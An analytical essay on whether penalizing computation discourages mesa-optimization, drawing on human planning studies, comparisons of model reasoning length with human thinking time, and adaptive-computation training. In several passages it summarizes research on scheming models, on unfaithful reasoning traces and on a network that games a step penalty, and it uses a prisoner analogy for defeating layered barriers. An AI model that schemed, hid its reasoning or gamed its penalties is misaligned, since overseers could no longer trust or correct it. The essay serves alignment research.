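The larger Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, each with several stages that must happen in order. A forward pass therefore amounts to between 62 and a few hundred neuron-like steps, or roughly a third of a second to two seconds of brain time. In serial depth, that is closer to a quick human response than to deliberation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a much higher upper bound for this model, 11,662, because they count simpler operations. Adding up 4,000 inputs in pairs, for example, takes 12 such operations in sequence, while a neuron does it in a single step.

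Reasoning tokens lift this limit, and 10,000 of them allow a chain of

62 × 10,000 = 620,000 layers

A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 10,000 tokens in 100 seconds. Neurons would need about 52 minutes to run the same number of serial steps at 5 milliseconds each. Chips and neurons run at such different speeds that serial depth can't be converted directly into waiting time.

The chain also has a bottleneck that a brain lacks. A later pass can read the internal results of earlier ones, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced, so this route never makes the chain longer than 62 layers. To go further, the model has to write its result as a token and start again from the first layer. With about 100,000 possible tokens, each carries at most 17 bits, whereas a person who keeps thinking carries forward the activity of the whole brain. A model is therefore much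 better suited to a long calculation that is easy to write down, such as a list of turns in a maze, than to one that is hard to put into words.

### The same deadline for every token

The comparison with reaction time works less well because animals can vary how long they take over a decision. A fly can shorten its take-off when a damselfly gets close, and a bumblebee can spend longer on a difficult flower. But a standard 62-layer network runs every token through all 62 layers, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a hard proof.

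A model that writes reasoning tokens can answer immediately or write more of them first, so the length of its written reasoning is a better counterpart to an animal's decision time than anything inside a forward pass. Some experimental architectures let a network skip its remaining layers on easy tokens or repeat layers on hard ones, which would give it a similar choice within a pass.

Even for reasoning tokens, the bees are an imperfect guide, because a bee that takes longer learns more about the flower, while a model that writes 1,000 more tokens is still working with the information it already had, unless it can run a program or look something up. If bees slow down when mistakes have worse consequences, that shows they will take more time to gather evidence, but not that they would think longer about the same evidence, which is what a reasoning-token budget controls.

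### Latency and total computation

Latency is the time between an input and the response, while total computation is the work done in between. Predation selects directly against latency, but parallel work can increase total computation without adding delay. In the earlier example of the planning prey, a full search six moves deep, with four options each time, simulates about 5,000 states and ends in 4,096 possible positions. At 5 milliseconds a state, simulating them one at a time takes 25 seconds. If a brain could follow all the branches at once, it would need six rounds of prediction, then 12 rounds of comparing positions in pairs. At 5 milliseconds a round, this would take 90 milliseconds, nearly 300 times less, for the same amount of simulation. Real brains surely can't predict a move in a single step, and Monte Carlo tree search loses some efficiency in parallel because it uses early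 attempts to choose later ones. But the example shows that a short deadline needn't rule out a large search.

Evolution has also reduced latency by making some nerve fibres thicker. The fly's giant fibre is about 7 thousandths of a millimetre across, far thicker than its neighbours, and a signal travels along it in 0.29 milliseconds. Chai and colleagues note that the energy needed to maintain a neuron grows with its volume. By a standard approximation, signal speed in this kind of fibre rises with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the diameter and 16 times the volume for the same length. Companies make a similar trade-off when they spread a model over more chips to generate each token sooner.

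Language models can also search in parallel. A model that writes 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each and picks the best generates 100,000 tokens, but with enough chips the user waits little longer than for one answer. A single chain of 100,000 tokens takes at least as much computation as the 100 answers and 100 times as long as one of them. A limit on response time rules out the long chain but allows the parallel answers, while a price per token makes both expensive. Pressure from predators resembles the limit on response time. Extra thinking uses so little of a brain's energy that animals have probably faced nothing as strict as a price on every token.

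## Experiments on human planning and what they imply about mesa-optimization

People are the easiest animals to test for search, because they will play hundreds of games under whatever time limit a researcher sets. They are also the usual example of a mesa-optimizer that evolution produced. How much they search, and what makes them stop, is therefore directly relevant to the 2019 hypothesis.

### How far ahead people look

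The most detailed estimates come from four-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe played on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The game has about 10<sup>16</sup> possible unfinished positions, too many for anyone to memorise a reply to each. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) fitted a computer model to people's moves. The model gives each position a quick score by counting patterns on the board. It then searches forward from the most promising moves, taking the opponent's best replies into account, and drops branches that score badly. It also sometimes misses a pattern, as a distracted person might.

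A player's moves can reveal how deeply they search. Suppose the move that looks best now loses to a trap four moves later. A player who keeps avoiding such traps fits a model with a large search tree better than one with a small tree. The researchers looked for the model settings that best predicted each player's moves. They then measured planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the model's search tree, counting both sides' moves.

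Most players had an estimated planning depth of 4 to 6. In games between 40 people, the model predicted 41% of the moves that weren't used to fit it, far more than chance, and versions without tree search did worse. Although the researchers fitted the model only to moves, its search trees also predicted how long people took (a correlation of about 0.35) and, in a smaller group, which squares they looked at (about 0.54). All of this would be hard to explain with a model that doesn't search.

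The estimated depth is less certain. The model stops searching at random, often long after its choice has settled, whereas people stop more sensibly. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave the model a better stopping rule, the estimated depths fell. They also note that players' own reports and some earlier studies suggest lower numbers. For chess, *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classical estimates of 3.6 to 5.4 moves on average for top players, but also a study that put grandmasters at 13.8. Comparisons between conditions are probably more reliable than these absolute figures.

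In one such comparison, thirty people played with time limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their estimated depth rose by about 0.6 of a move between the shortest limit and the longest, but their results didn't improve. According to the model, people with more time also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit of looking further.

Practice had a larger effect. Over five sessions, another 30 players came to plan about one move deeper and also played faster. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 rating points these players gained to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The quick scores, the part of the model closest to stored knowledge, got slightly worse. Among 1,000 users of a phone version, planning depth also increased, but the scores, which had started out worse, improved.

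In this game, practice seems to have made each step of the search quicker, so people could search further in less time. We might have expected it to replace search with stored responses instead.

### Cutting branches short

People can't consider every branch of a decision tree when they plan many moves ahead. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied which branches people ignore. Their 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two different boxes, and every move gained or lost money. The volunteers knew how many moves they had, from two to eight, with eight moves allowing 256 possible sequences. On half the trials, they had to enter the whole sequence before seeing any of it carried out.

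A model that examined every sequence to the end matched 77% of people's choices, where guessing would match 50%. The best model matched 91%. It sometimes stopped examining a sequence before its end, and was more likely to stop just after a large loss. In 40 of the 46 volunteers, this tendency was stronger than the general tendency to stop. The model also favoured boxes that had yielded large rewards in the past, even when too few moves remained to collect the reward.

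Suppose a move loses 70 and the next one gains 140. Someone who stops planning at the loss sees −70 and avoids a path worth +70. The researchers varied the size of the large loss between groups to see whether people would stop doing this when it reduced their earnings. In the group with losses of 140, avoiding them was harmless, since an equally good sequence without a large loss was always available. Avoiding them reduced earnings in the group with losses of 100, and reduced them most in the group with losses of 70. People stopped planning at large losses about as readily in all three groups.

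Huys and colleagues conclude that this pruning is a reflex, and they found it even after accounting for people's general dislike of losses. In the terms used here, it is a stored rule that determines where people search. In a tree of three moves, cutting one branch at a large loss removes nearly half the work. If selection for less effortful thinking produced the reflex, which is a guess, it changed how people search but did not eliminate search.

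### Watching people plan

People can make the same choice after very different amounts of thought, so their moves are only indirect evidence of what they considered. van Opheusden and colleagues cite research in which psychologists made the steps of planning visible and found that people came close to the best rule for when to stop planning. Participants planned a three-move route for a spider on a web, where each location hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. They could click on a location to reveal its value, but had to wait three seconds after each click. The task had eight possible routes and more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks.

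On average, participants earned 0.9 points less per round than the best planner could have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.9 points more than they would have earned by clicking at random. They tended to stop clicking once they had found a good route, especially if it was well ahead of the next best. An ideal planner would have given that lead more weight than they did. When the researchers put the largest gains and losses at the ends of the routes, participants clicked on the ends first and worked backwards.

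People also adapted their planning to the problem in an experiment without clicks, which may themselves change how people plan. Eluchans and colleagues had people trace a path on a phone that collected every gem in a grid without crossing the same point twice. In some puzzles, always heading for the nearest gem worked. In others, it led to a dead end, and the player had to plan for as many as eight gems at once. The researchers compared the path each person drew before first backtracking with the paths of eight computer planners, each of which planned a fixed number of gems ahead. At every level of difficulty, the best match was the planner that planned just far enough ahead to solve the puzzle. A gem can be several steps away, so these depths aren't comparable with moves in a board game.

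People search much less in a game they have never played. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, invented variations on tic-tac-toe and had 302 people each play some of them once. One model searched one move ahead and scored the result by general rules, such as whether the move helped to complete a line or block the opponent's. It predicted people's moves better than a model that searched about five moves deep, and it was the best of three models in 37 of 41 games. It also evaluated about 500 times fewer positions than the deep model. Towards the end of a game, when fewer moves remained to consider, versions that searched further ahead predicted moves about as well.

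Looking one move ahead is still search, because the player generates moves, predicts the resulting positions and compares them. But the result complicates the toy model, in which unfamiliar situations favour search. People playing a new game have no stored replies, but they also lack the knowledge that makes deep search efficient. In four-in-a-row, the players with the most practice searched furthest.

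### What a second costs in chess

Online chess lets researchers measure what people lose by thinking, because each player has a clock and loses the game if it runs out. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed 12.5 million games. For every position, a chess program chose a move after looking one move ahead and again after looking 15 ahead. The benefit of computation was the difference in the chance of winning between the two moves, ignoring the clock, so it was zero if both searches chose the same move.

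Players thought longer when the benefit was greater. In ten-minute games, average thinking time was about 6.7 seconds longer when thinking could add 40 percentage points to the chance of winning than when it could add nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players adjusted their thinking time to the position slightly more than weaker players did.

Players can't know the benefit of thinking before they have thought. Their thinking times followed a second measure more closely, which estimates how likely more thought is to change the choice. They also slowed down when several moves looked about equally good, even if their first choice turned out to be right.

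To measure how using up time affects the chance of winning, Russek and colleagues compared how often players won from equally good positions with different amounts of time left. Each second used reduced the chance of winning, and by more than the second before, particularly when little time remained. From these figures they calculated the longest that a player should be willing to think for a given benefit. The calculated times reproduced the main pattern in the real thinking times, with two exceptions. Players sped up less than they should have as their clocks ran down, and they played quickly at the start, probably because they had prepared their openings.

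Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, examined how time limits affected play in two positions that came up thousands of times. Looking ahead raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points in one position and made no difference in the other. Players with longer time limits thought for longer, mostly in the position where looking ahead helped, and their moves improved only there. The improvement levelled off after the shortest limits, and weaker players gained most from having more time. The study covers only two positions, but it shows why a time limit might have little effect on the quality of play, since in many positions thinking longer doesn't lead to a better move.

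### When another option is worth considering

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives a general account of behaviour like this. Older theories of rationality described what someone with unlimited time and mental capacity would do, whereas resource-rational analysis identifies the way of thinking that would work best within a person's limits. For planning, this means searching as long as the expected gain from considering another option outweighs the time and mental effort required. People needn't calculate either, since a feel for when to stop would produce the same behaviour.

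As an example with invented figures, suppose that options have values from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and that the best one found so far is worth b. A new option beats it with probability (100 − b)/100, and by (100 − b)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain from considering one more is therefore

(100 − b)<sup>2</sup> / 200

Someone with a habit worth 80 would find a better option 20% of the time, by an average of 10, for an expected gain of 2. If considering each option subtracts 4 from the result, following the habit is better. In an unfamiliar situation where the habit is worth only 50, the expected gain is 12.5, so searching is better. This remains true until they find an option worth at least about 72, which takes 3.5 options on average.

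| Cost of considering an option | Search stops when the best is worth | Average options considered, habit worth 50 | Average options considered, habit worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 72 | 3.5 | None |
| 15 | Never starts | None | None |

Raising the cost from 1 to 4 halves the amount of search in the unfamiliar situation and eliminates it in the familiar one. A cost above 12.5 eliminates search in both.

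A theory like this risks explaining too much. If someone considers three or four options, we can always call that rational by assuming a cost of about 4. The chess study avoids this problem by measuring the cost separately from the thinking times. Huys's volunteers also kept pruning reflexively when it lost them money, which fits poorly with a mind that weighs every step. Reflexive pruning might still be a good rule on average across the situations in which people use it.

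### The argument from human planning

The argument itself is short:

1. Evolution penalised costly computation.
2. Humans nevertheless search for ways to reach goals of their own.
3. Therefore, pressure to reduce the cost of computation does not exclude mesa-optimization.

The first premise is true, but it is strongest for time, because slow decisions can be fatal while thinking uses little extra energy.

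The experiments support the first half of the second premise, that humans search, and give a small illustration of the second half. van Opheusden and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour however well they played, and people still looked several moves ahead to win a game that did nothing for their survival or their number of children. The players were searching for a way to get four in a row, though evolution may well have favoured a taste for winning because it was often useful.

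The argument also tacitly assumes that evolution produced the search. People might partly learn to plan during childhood, in which case learning within a lifetime would share the role of base optimizer. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because a system that learns to search is still a mesa-optimizer, and a child's brain works under the same limits on time and energy.

If the premises hold, they refute the claim that cost pressure always removes search, since one exception is enough, but not the weaker claim that it makes search rarer or shallower. The 2019 hypothesis is closer to the weaker claim, since under it a time penalty disfavours mesa-optimizers but doesn't necessarily rule them out.

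The experiments fit the weak claim fairly well. People looked less far ahead under tighter time limits and thought less when more thinking would help little. However, these are adjustments that one person makes from move to move, so they don't show that selection under the same pressure would produce fewer minds able to search.

Human planning is also compatible with the intermediate claim that a heavy enough penalty eliminates search. In the toy model, search is never worthwhile once the running cost c reaches 1. Our ancestors may never have faced a cost close to that, or the limit on genetic information may have favoured search strongly enough to outweigh it.

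### Is a person who rarely searches a mesa-optimizer?

Some people who discuss mesa-optimization deny that humans are mesa-optimizers. They argue that most of what we do is habit, imitation or reflex, and that no single goal describes our behaviour well. A theory that treated people as constantly searching for the best way to satisfy one objective would make many wrong predictions.

One reply in an online debate about the term compares three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans to get out. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day but spends the other hour working on an escape, so a prison governor should worry about him nearly as much as about Alice. If the prison has five independent barriers that each work 90% of the time, the chance that Carol finds all five open at once is 1 in 100,000, but Bob can look for a way to make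 them all fail together.

This reply seems right for the argument from human planning, whose second premise requires only that people sometimes search for ways to achieve their own ends. Nobody in the debate denied that they do, for example when they work out how to pay off a debt. The objection is more serious for anyone who wants to find a system's goal by locating the search inside it, because much of Bob's behaviour does not come from search, and a system could pursue unwanted ends competently without any explicit search. The weak claim also predicts that most behaviour is not search.

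### Culture as a store of other people's searches

A second objection is that humans do well because they copy one another, not because each person is good at planning. Language and imitation let a group build knowledge that no member could have worked out alone. On this view, much of the behaviour that looks like the product of search is a stored policy that people learned from their parents and neighbours.

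Defenders of search answer that someone had to think of the steam engine, and that people did so without generations of selection for better engineers. This is only a partial answer, because tools can also improve through accidental changes that others copy, which requires no foresight. The experiments are better evidence. Collins and colleagues used games that were almost all new to the players, so there was no traditional way to play them, and people still compared the results of possible moves. However, the players looked only one move ahead and had a lifetime's experience of similar games.

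Culture reduces the amount of search that people need to do. If one person spends an hour working out how to make a fish trap and 1,000 others copy it, the search took less than four seconds per user. People can also benefit later from their own searches. Schut, Russek and colleagues report in *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking* that players who think for longer learn more, so some of the benefit of a search may come in later games. Both effects make an occasional long search worthwhile even under strong pressure to decide quickly. But they also mean that a species can depend heavily on the results of search while most of its members do very little of it.

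### One species, studied by its own members

Humans are only one species, so they provide little evidence about how often cost pressure leaves search intact. Suppose search survives in either 90% or 10% of the lineages that evolve large brains under such pressure, and we initially consider the two possibilities equally likely. If we had picked one lineage at random and found that it could plan, the 90% possibility would now be nine times as likely as the 10% one.

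But we didn't pick our lineage at random. Only a creature that can plan, or something close to it, is likely to ask why brains search. Provided that planning evolved at least somewhere, whoever asks the question will find it in their own species, whether the true figure is 90% or 10%. On this reasoning, human planning leaves the odds where they started. (Some philosophers would keep the ratio of nine to one, because they think we should favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist.)

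Despite both problems, human planning still refutes the strong claim that cost pressure always removes search. If that claim were true, no species would plan, however many evolved. But the problems do undermine any attempt to estimate from the human case how likely search is under a given pressure.

Evidence from other animals avoids part of the difficulty, since we could have asked the question even if rats never planned. van Opheusden and colleagues cite studies in which cells that record an animal's location became active along routes it might take next, especially when it paused at a junction. Other researchers have found signs of planning in rodents using tasks adapted from a two-step choice task for people. But rats may have inherited their planning machinery from an ancestor they share with us, in which case they add little independent evidence. A better test would be a lineage that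 split from ours before either could plan.

The details of human planning are also less affected. A species needs some ability to plan before it can study planning, but it doesn't need to prune its search after large losses or spend an extra 6.7 seconds on a promising chess position. These features could have been different, so they remain useful evidence about how a mind that searches copes with limited time.

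## Side-by-side tests of human thinking time and model reasoning length

Online chess players think for longer in positions where thinking helps more. Language models that write reasoning tokens also write more on some problems than on others. Researchers can give people and models the same problems and test whether models write more on the ones that take people longer. A match would not necessarily mean that people and models face similar costs or search in a similar way.

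### Seven kinds of problem

In the best-known comparison, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, logic and intuitive reasoning, to volunteers and to models trained to write out their reasoning. They timed the people but counted tokens for the models, because a model's response time depends largely on its hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens. The most of both went to the ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turned into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

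*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and human response times averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem and was 0.97 across the seven kinds. Within a single kind of problem, token counts therefore account for roughly a third of the variation in people's times (0.57 squared).

The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds because it rests on seven averages, one for each kind of problem, and a single extreme point can produce a correlation that high. As an invented example, suppose that six kinds of problem take between 1 and 3 units of effort, with no relation between people's effort and models' effort, and that a seventh takes 30 units for both. The correlation across all seven is then above 0.99.

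The ARC puzzles can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and Wang left them out, tested two other models and still found a correlation of about 0.89. But that figure comes from only six points, two of them arithmetic, and its rough 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 0.99.

### Three objections

PNAS, the journal that published the study, printed three critical letters in 2026, with a reply to each. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) doubted that the reasoning tokens helped the models solve the problems. They changed the length of the reasoning written by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, or removed it. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six kinds of problem. The model also wrote about as much for single-digit sums as for double-digit sums, although people took longer on the double-digit ones.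 Vankov and colleagues suspect that harder problems come with longer worked solutions in the training data, and that models reproduce this pattern whether or not they need the extra computation.

De Varda and colleagues replied that token counts do rise with difficulty, starting from a low minimum for trivial sums. They also pointed out that changing the effort setting substantially changes accuracy on the ARC puzzles, as Wang (2026) notes in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. The other problems may be too easy for this test, because a longer trace can't improve accuracy on a sum the model gets right without writing anything. The unnecessary tokens are still relevant to the comparison with brains, since we would expect a system under strong pressure to save tokens not to write them.

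Yueqing Hu, the first author of the effort-setting study, objected that the written reasoning might be "performative scaffolding", text that makes a good answer more likely without representing the computation that produces it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several results consistent with this view. In one, strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. In another, between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal influence on models' answers to maths questions.

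De Varda and colleagues answered that a trace needn't be faithful for its length to reflect how much thinking a problem takes. This seems right about computation, because generating a dot takes as many FLOPs as generating a word. But it also means that a trace that appears to compare several plans isn't good evidence that the network compared them.

In the third letter, Dujmović used an analogy between a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave similarly without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming only that the match between human thinking time and model reasoning length needs explaining, not that humans and models share an algorithm. This concession matters a lot for mesa-optimization, because whether a system searches depends on its algorithm.

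### A setting that changed very little

Hu and Wang tested whether the match between human thinking time and model reasoning length depends on how much effort a model is set to use. They ran gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high effort. The setting had a weak effect. On arithmetic, the models wrote almost the same number of tokens at high effort as at low. On the other problems, token counts differed little between settings compared with how much they differed between kinds of problem. They conclude that the setting is an upper limit, and that the models learned during training how to divide their tokens among problems.

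The correlations with human times also stayed almost the same. Hu and Wang tested for a change using Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if the setting matters with how probable they are if it doesn't. The three comparisons gave values between 0.41 and 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as probable if the setting made no difference. By convention, a ratio below 3 is inconclusive. Hu and Wang also warned that a stable match would be uninformative if the setting didn't change the length of the traces, and it mostly didn't. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a tight token budget would do.

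Their arithmetic results are more useful. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways, such as with and without carrying, for both models and for sums in numeric and verbal form. The harder sums got more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, though these are closer to 16 independent checks because the effort setting had so little effect. Carrying clearly slowed people down on numeric sums but not on verbal ones, and the larger model showed the same difference. This difference is hard to explain if the model pads every answer from a fixed template. It is easier to reconcile with Vankov's suggestion about training data, because worked solutions are probably longer for sums that involve carrying.

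### Models that copy reasoning

Developers often build a small reasoning model by training it to reproduce a larger model's reasoning traces, a method called distillation. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether the match between reasoning length and human thinking time persists after distillation. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with six models distilled from it, and compared the distilled models with six ordinary models of the same sizes and families, prompted to think step by step.

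| Models | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the source of the traces | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, not trained to write long reasoning | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six ordinary models | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Six distilled models | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The distilled models got more answers right than the ordinary ones but matched people less well, so a model can become more accurate without dividing its effort as people do. Much of the match also seems to come from something other than reinforcement learning on reasoning, since the ordinary models reached 0.53.

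Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to how the two kinds of training treat a long trace. Reinforcement learning reinforces the trace only if it leads to a correct answer, while a model that learns by copying gets as much credit for reproducing filler as for reproducing a crucial step. They also found that distilled models used about 2.44 times as many tokens for their accuracy as the ordinary ones, which they describe as a fixed multiplier regardless of difficulty.

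However, a fixed multiplier can't explain the poorer match. The researchers calculated their correlations on logarithms, and multiplying every trace length by 2.44 adds the same amount to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The distilled models must also have lengthened some traces much more than others, which an average multiplier doesn't show.

### People give up and models carry on

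All these correlations compare one problem with another. Wang instead used the data that de Varda and colleagues released to test whether successful attempts at a given problem take longer than failed ones. The main test used 400 ARC puzzles, 4,091 human attempts and reasoning models released in 2025.

For people, successful attempts at a puzzle typically took about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. For models, failed attempts were about 26% longer than successful ones. When all puzzles were pooled, the models' failures were more than twice as long as their successes, but much of that gap arose because hard puzzles produce both long traces and mistakes. The puzzles were very hard for these models. DeepSeek-R1 failed 237 of 298, and QwQ-32B failed 380 of 400.

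Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the adjusted figure for models compares different models on the same puzzle. It doesn't show that any one model writes more when it is about to fail. The human data don't identify the participants, so they also can't separate differences between people from changes within one person. Careful people may take longer and make fewer mistakes, even if nobody gives up early.

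The contrast between people and models also appeared in questions about everyday physical and social situations. In a set of relational puzzles, though, correct answers took longer for both people and models once Wang adjusted for the puzzle, but each model made only five to eight mistakes, too few to support a firm conclusion. Closed models may behave like the open ones. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* reports that OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds on surgery questions it got wrong and 2.0 seconds on those it got right, but this comparison didn't adjust for question difficulty.

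### Is a price missing?

A natural explanation is that volunteers who think for longer give up time they could spend on something else, whereas reinforcement learning doesn't penalize models for using more tokens unless the developer adds a penalty. Wang applies the rule from resource-rational analysis that another step is worth taking only if the expected improvement outweighs the downside of taking it. If steps have no downside, a solver should continue whenever another step might help.

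An example with invented figures shows how much this could explain. A solver can take up to 20 steps on a problem. Half of all attempts are promising, with a 20% chance of success at each step, and half are nearly hopeless, with a 1% chance. When steps are penalized, the penalty for each is 5% of the value of a solution.

| Solver | Average steps in a success | Average steps in a failure |
|---|---|---|
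| Steps are free | 6 | 20 |
| Steps have a price, and the solver recognises a hopeless attempt after one step | 5 | 1 |
| Steps have a price, and the solver can't tell the two kinds of attempt apart | 3 | 7 |

When steps carry no penalty, the solver has no reason to stop, so every failure runs to the limit, as in the models' pattern. With a penalty on each step, a solver that can recognise a hopeless attempt spends less time on failures than on successes, which matches the human pattern. The third solver faces the same penalty but still spends longer on failures, because it can judge an attempt only by its lack of progress and gives up after seven unsuccessful steps. The models' persistence could therefore come from the lack of a penalty, from a poor ability to detect when they are stuck, or from both.

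Some evidence supports each side. On the ARC puzzles, failed traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of similar length. This might mean that the models detect a problem but continue anyway, although the words may not reflect what the network is computing. On the relational puzzles, DeepSeek-V3 also wrote longer answers when it was wrong, despite having no separate reasoning trace, so at least some of the pattern doesn't depend on training a model to reason at length. Wang raises a third possibility, that training may have rewarded features of long answers for their own sake. In that case, continuing would increase the reward instead of reducing it.

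Wang proposes repeatedly running the same model on the same problems with random token budgets. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, continuing to reason would be a reasonable policy even though many long attempts fail. If accuracy levelled off while the reasoning traces kept growing, the extra tokens would be mostly waste. This test would measure what additional reasoning achieves, but not whether a penalty on reasoning length would have stopped it. To find that out, researchers have to change the penalty during training and see what the model learns.

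### What the match supports

The match between human thinking time and model reasoning length is good evidence that many of the same problems are hard for both people and reasoning models. The simplest explanation is that these problems take more work. Adding three numbers requires more steps than adding two by almost any method, and both people and models took longer to add three.

The correlation between human response times and model token counts isn't evidence that people and models face the same cost pressure. Response times and token counts measure how much thinking people and models do, not what they lose by doing it. A penalty on thinking that halved the length of every trace would leave the correlation unchanged, just as the multiplier of 2.44 would. The contrast between failures and successes is more sensitive to a penalty, and people and models differed in that contrast.

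The match between human thinking time and model reasoning length also does not show that people and models search in the same way, or that either searches at all. A larger maze takes longer both for someone who traces branches on a map and for someone who walks with a hand on the left wall, but only the first is searching. In an example from The Decoder, a person solved a checkerboard logic problem with a short argument from the layout of the colours, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens, listing coordinates one by one and moving back and forth between hypotheses.

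## Training experiments that put a price on computation

Training experiments can directly test whether penalizing computation changes how a network uses it. Researchers lower the network's score for every step or token it uses, then look at what it stops doing.

### How large an effect to expect

In a 2023 report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith estimated how much extra thinking a deceptive model, or schemer, would have to do. He imagined a network with 1,000 layers that takes fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If the network needs ten of those steps to work out that it should perform well, this reasoning uses

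10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

of the compute it could have spent on the task itself.

Carlsmith compared this with the bits a schemer might save by having a simpler goal. He guessed that pointing to a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. His best guess was that the extra thinking matters more than the simpler goal, but he doubted that training is sensitive to either. Training can have slack, meaning that small inefficiencies persist, and he thought differences of this size could easily be noise compared with the effects of scratchpad length or when training stops.

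His 0.1% figure refers to a short detour before the task begins. A search that does the task itself could take up most of the steps, so a penalty on computation should affect it much more.

Roger (2025), in *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, guessed that pressure to use less computation doesn't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone. He made a testable prediction about a model that begins its reasoning with a short passage of scheming. He gave a 75% chance that as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero received would fail to remove the passage, even with a mild length penalty.

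His two reasons are slack and poor exploration. If every answer the model tries begins with the passage, training cannot reward a shorter answer that leaves it out. A commenter under the post described an experimental OpenAI model that wrote at great length about what its reward might be. Extra reasoning can evidently survive training, though in that case it may have helped the model score well.

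### Learned stopping rules

Since gradient descent can't respond to a price on an ordinary forward pass, researchers first had to build networks that could choose when to stop. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this with a network that applies the same layers repeatedly. At each step, an extra output gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these numbers add up to 0.99. Its answer is an average over all the steps, weighted by the same numbers. Training minimises

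prediction error + τ × ponder cost

where the ponder cost is the number of steps plus a small remainder that makes it possible to calculate a gradient. Without this term, the network would keep going for as long as it could.

One of Graves's tests was parity. The network received 64 numbers at once, each 1, −1 or 0, and had to output whether the number of 1s was odd. Networks limited to one step were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the penalty τ at 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5%. Networks with a lower penalty learned faster and made fewer mistakes.

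Graves speculated that a higher penalty made the networks work out the parity of a larger chunk at each step and then combine the chunks. If so, the penalty moved some of the work into fewer, larger steps.

He also found that networks can avoid a badly designed price. He tried charging for the expected number of steps, treating each halting number as a probability of stopping. Suppose the first number is 0.98, the next eight are 0, and the tenth is 1. The network runs for ten steps, but the expected number is

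0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18

The tenth step has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, so the network produces an output there large enough to outweigh the first step's output. This lets it use ten steps of computation while being penalized for about one.

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the price with a target. At step n, the network stops with probability λ<sub>n</sub> if it hasn't stopped already, so the chance that it stops at exactly that step is

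p<sub>n</sub> = λ<sub>n</sub> × (1 − λ<sub>1</sub>) × … × (1 − λ<sub>n−1</sub>)

Training adds a penalty if the network's probabilities of stopping at each step differ from a preset distribution. Researchers choose the average number of steps in that distribution as a target. On the parity task, networks with a target of ten steps settled at about three, and networks failed only when the target was roughly one. A network trained on inputs with up to 48 non-zero numbers took about five steps on harder inputs with 49 to 96 and got nearly all of them right.

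*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reported less encouraging results for a PonderNet-style rule trained on binary addition. The rule often ended up stopping at nearly the same point every time. A rule trained by reinforcement learning was more accurate and more stable.

Neither parity nor addition requires search, so these experiments are mainly useful for showing how networks respond to a penalty on computation. The networks use fewer steps, and they fail when the penalty leaves them too few to complete the task.

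### Taking length off the reward

A language model that writes its reasoning already has a stopping rule, because it chooses when to answer. Developers can therefore put the price into the reward. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, gave a wrong answer 0 and a correct one

1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are for the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same problem, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 for very short answers to 1 for very long ones. Since α is below 1, a correct answer of any length scores higher than a wrong one.

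Here is when a longer attempt still pays. Suppose that α is 0.2 and that correct answers average 3,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,000 (invented figures). A correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.946, and one of 4,000 tokens earns 0.854. The longer attempt has the higher expected reward if its chance of success is at least

0.946 / 0.854 = 1.11

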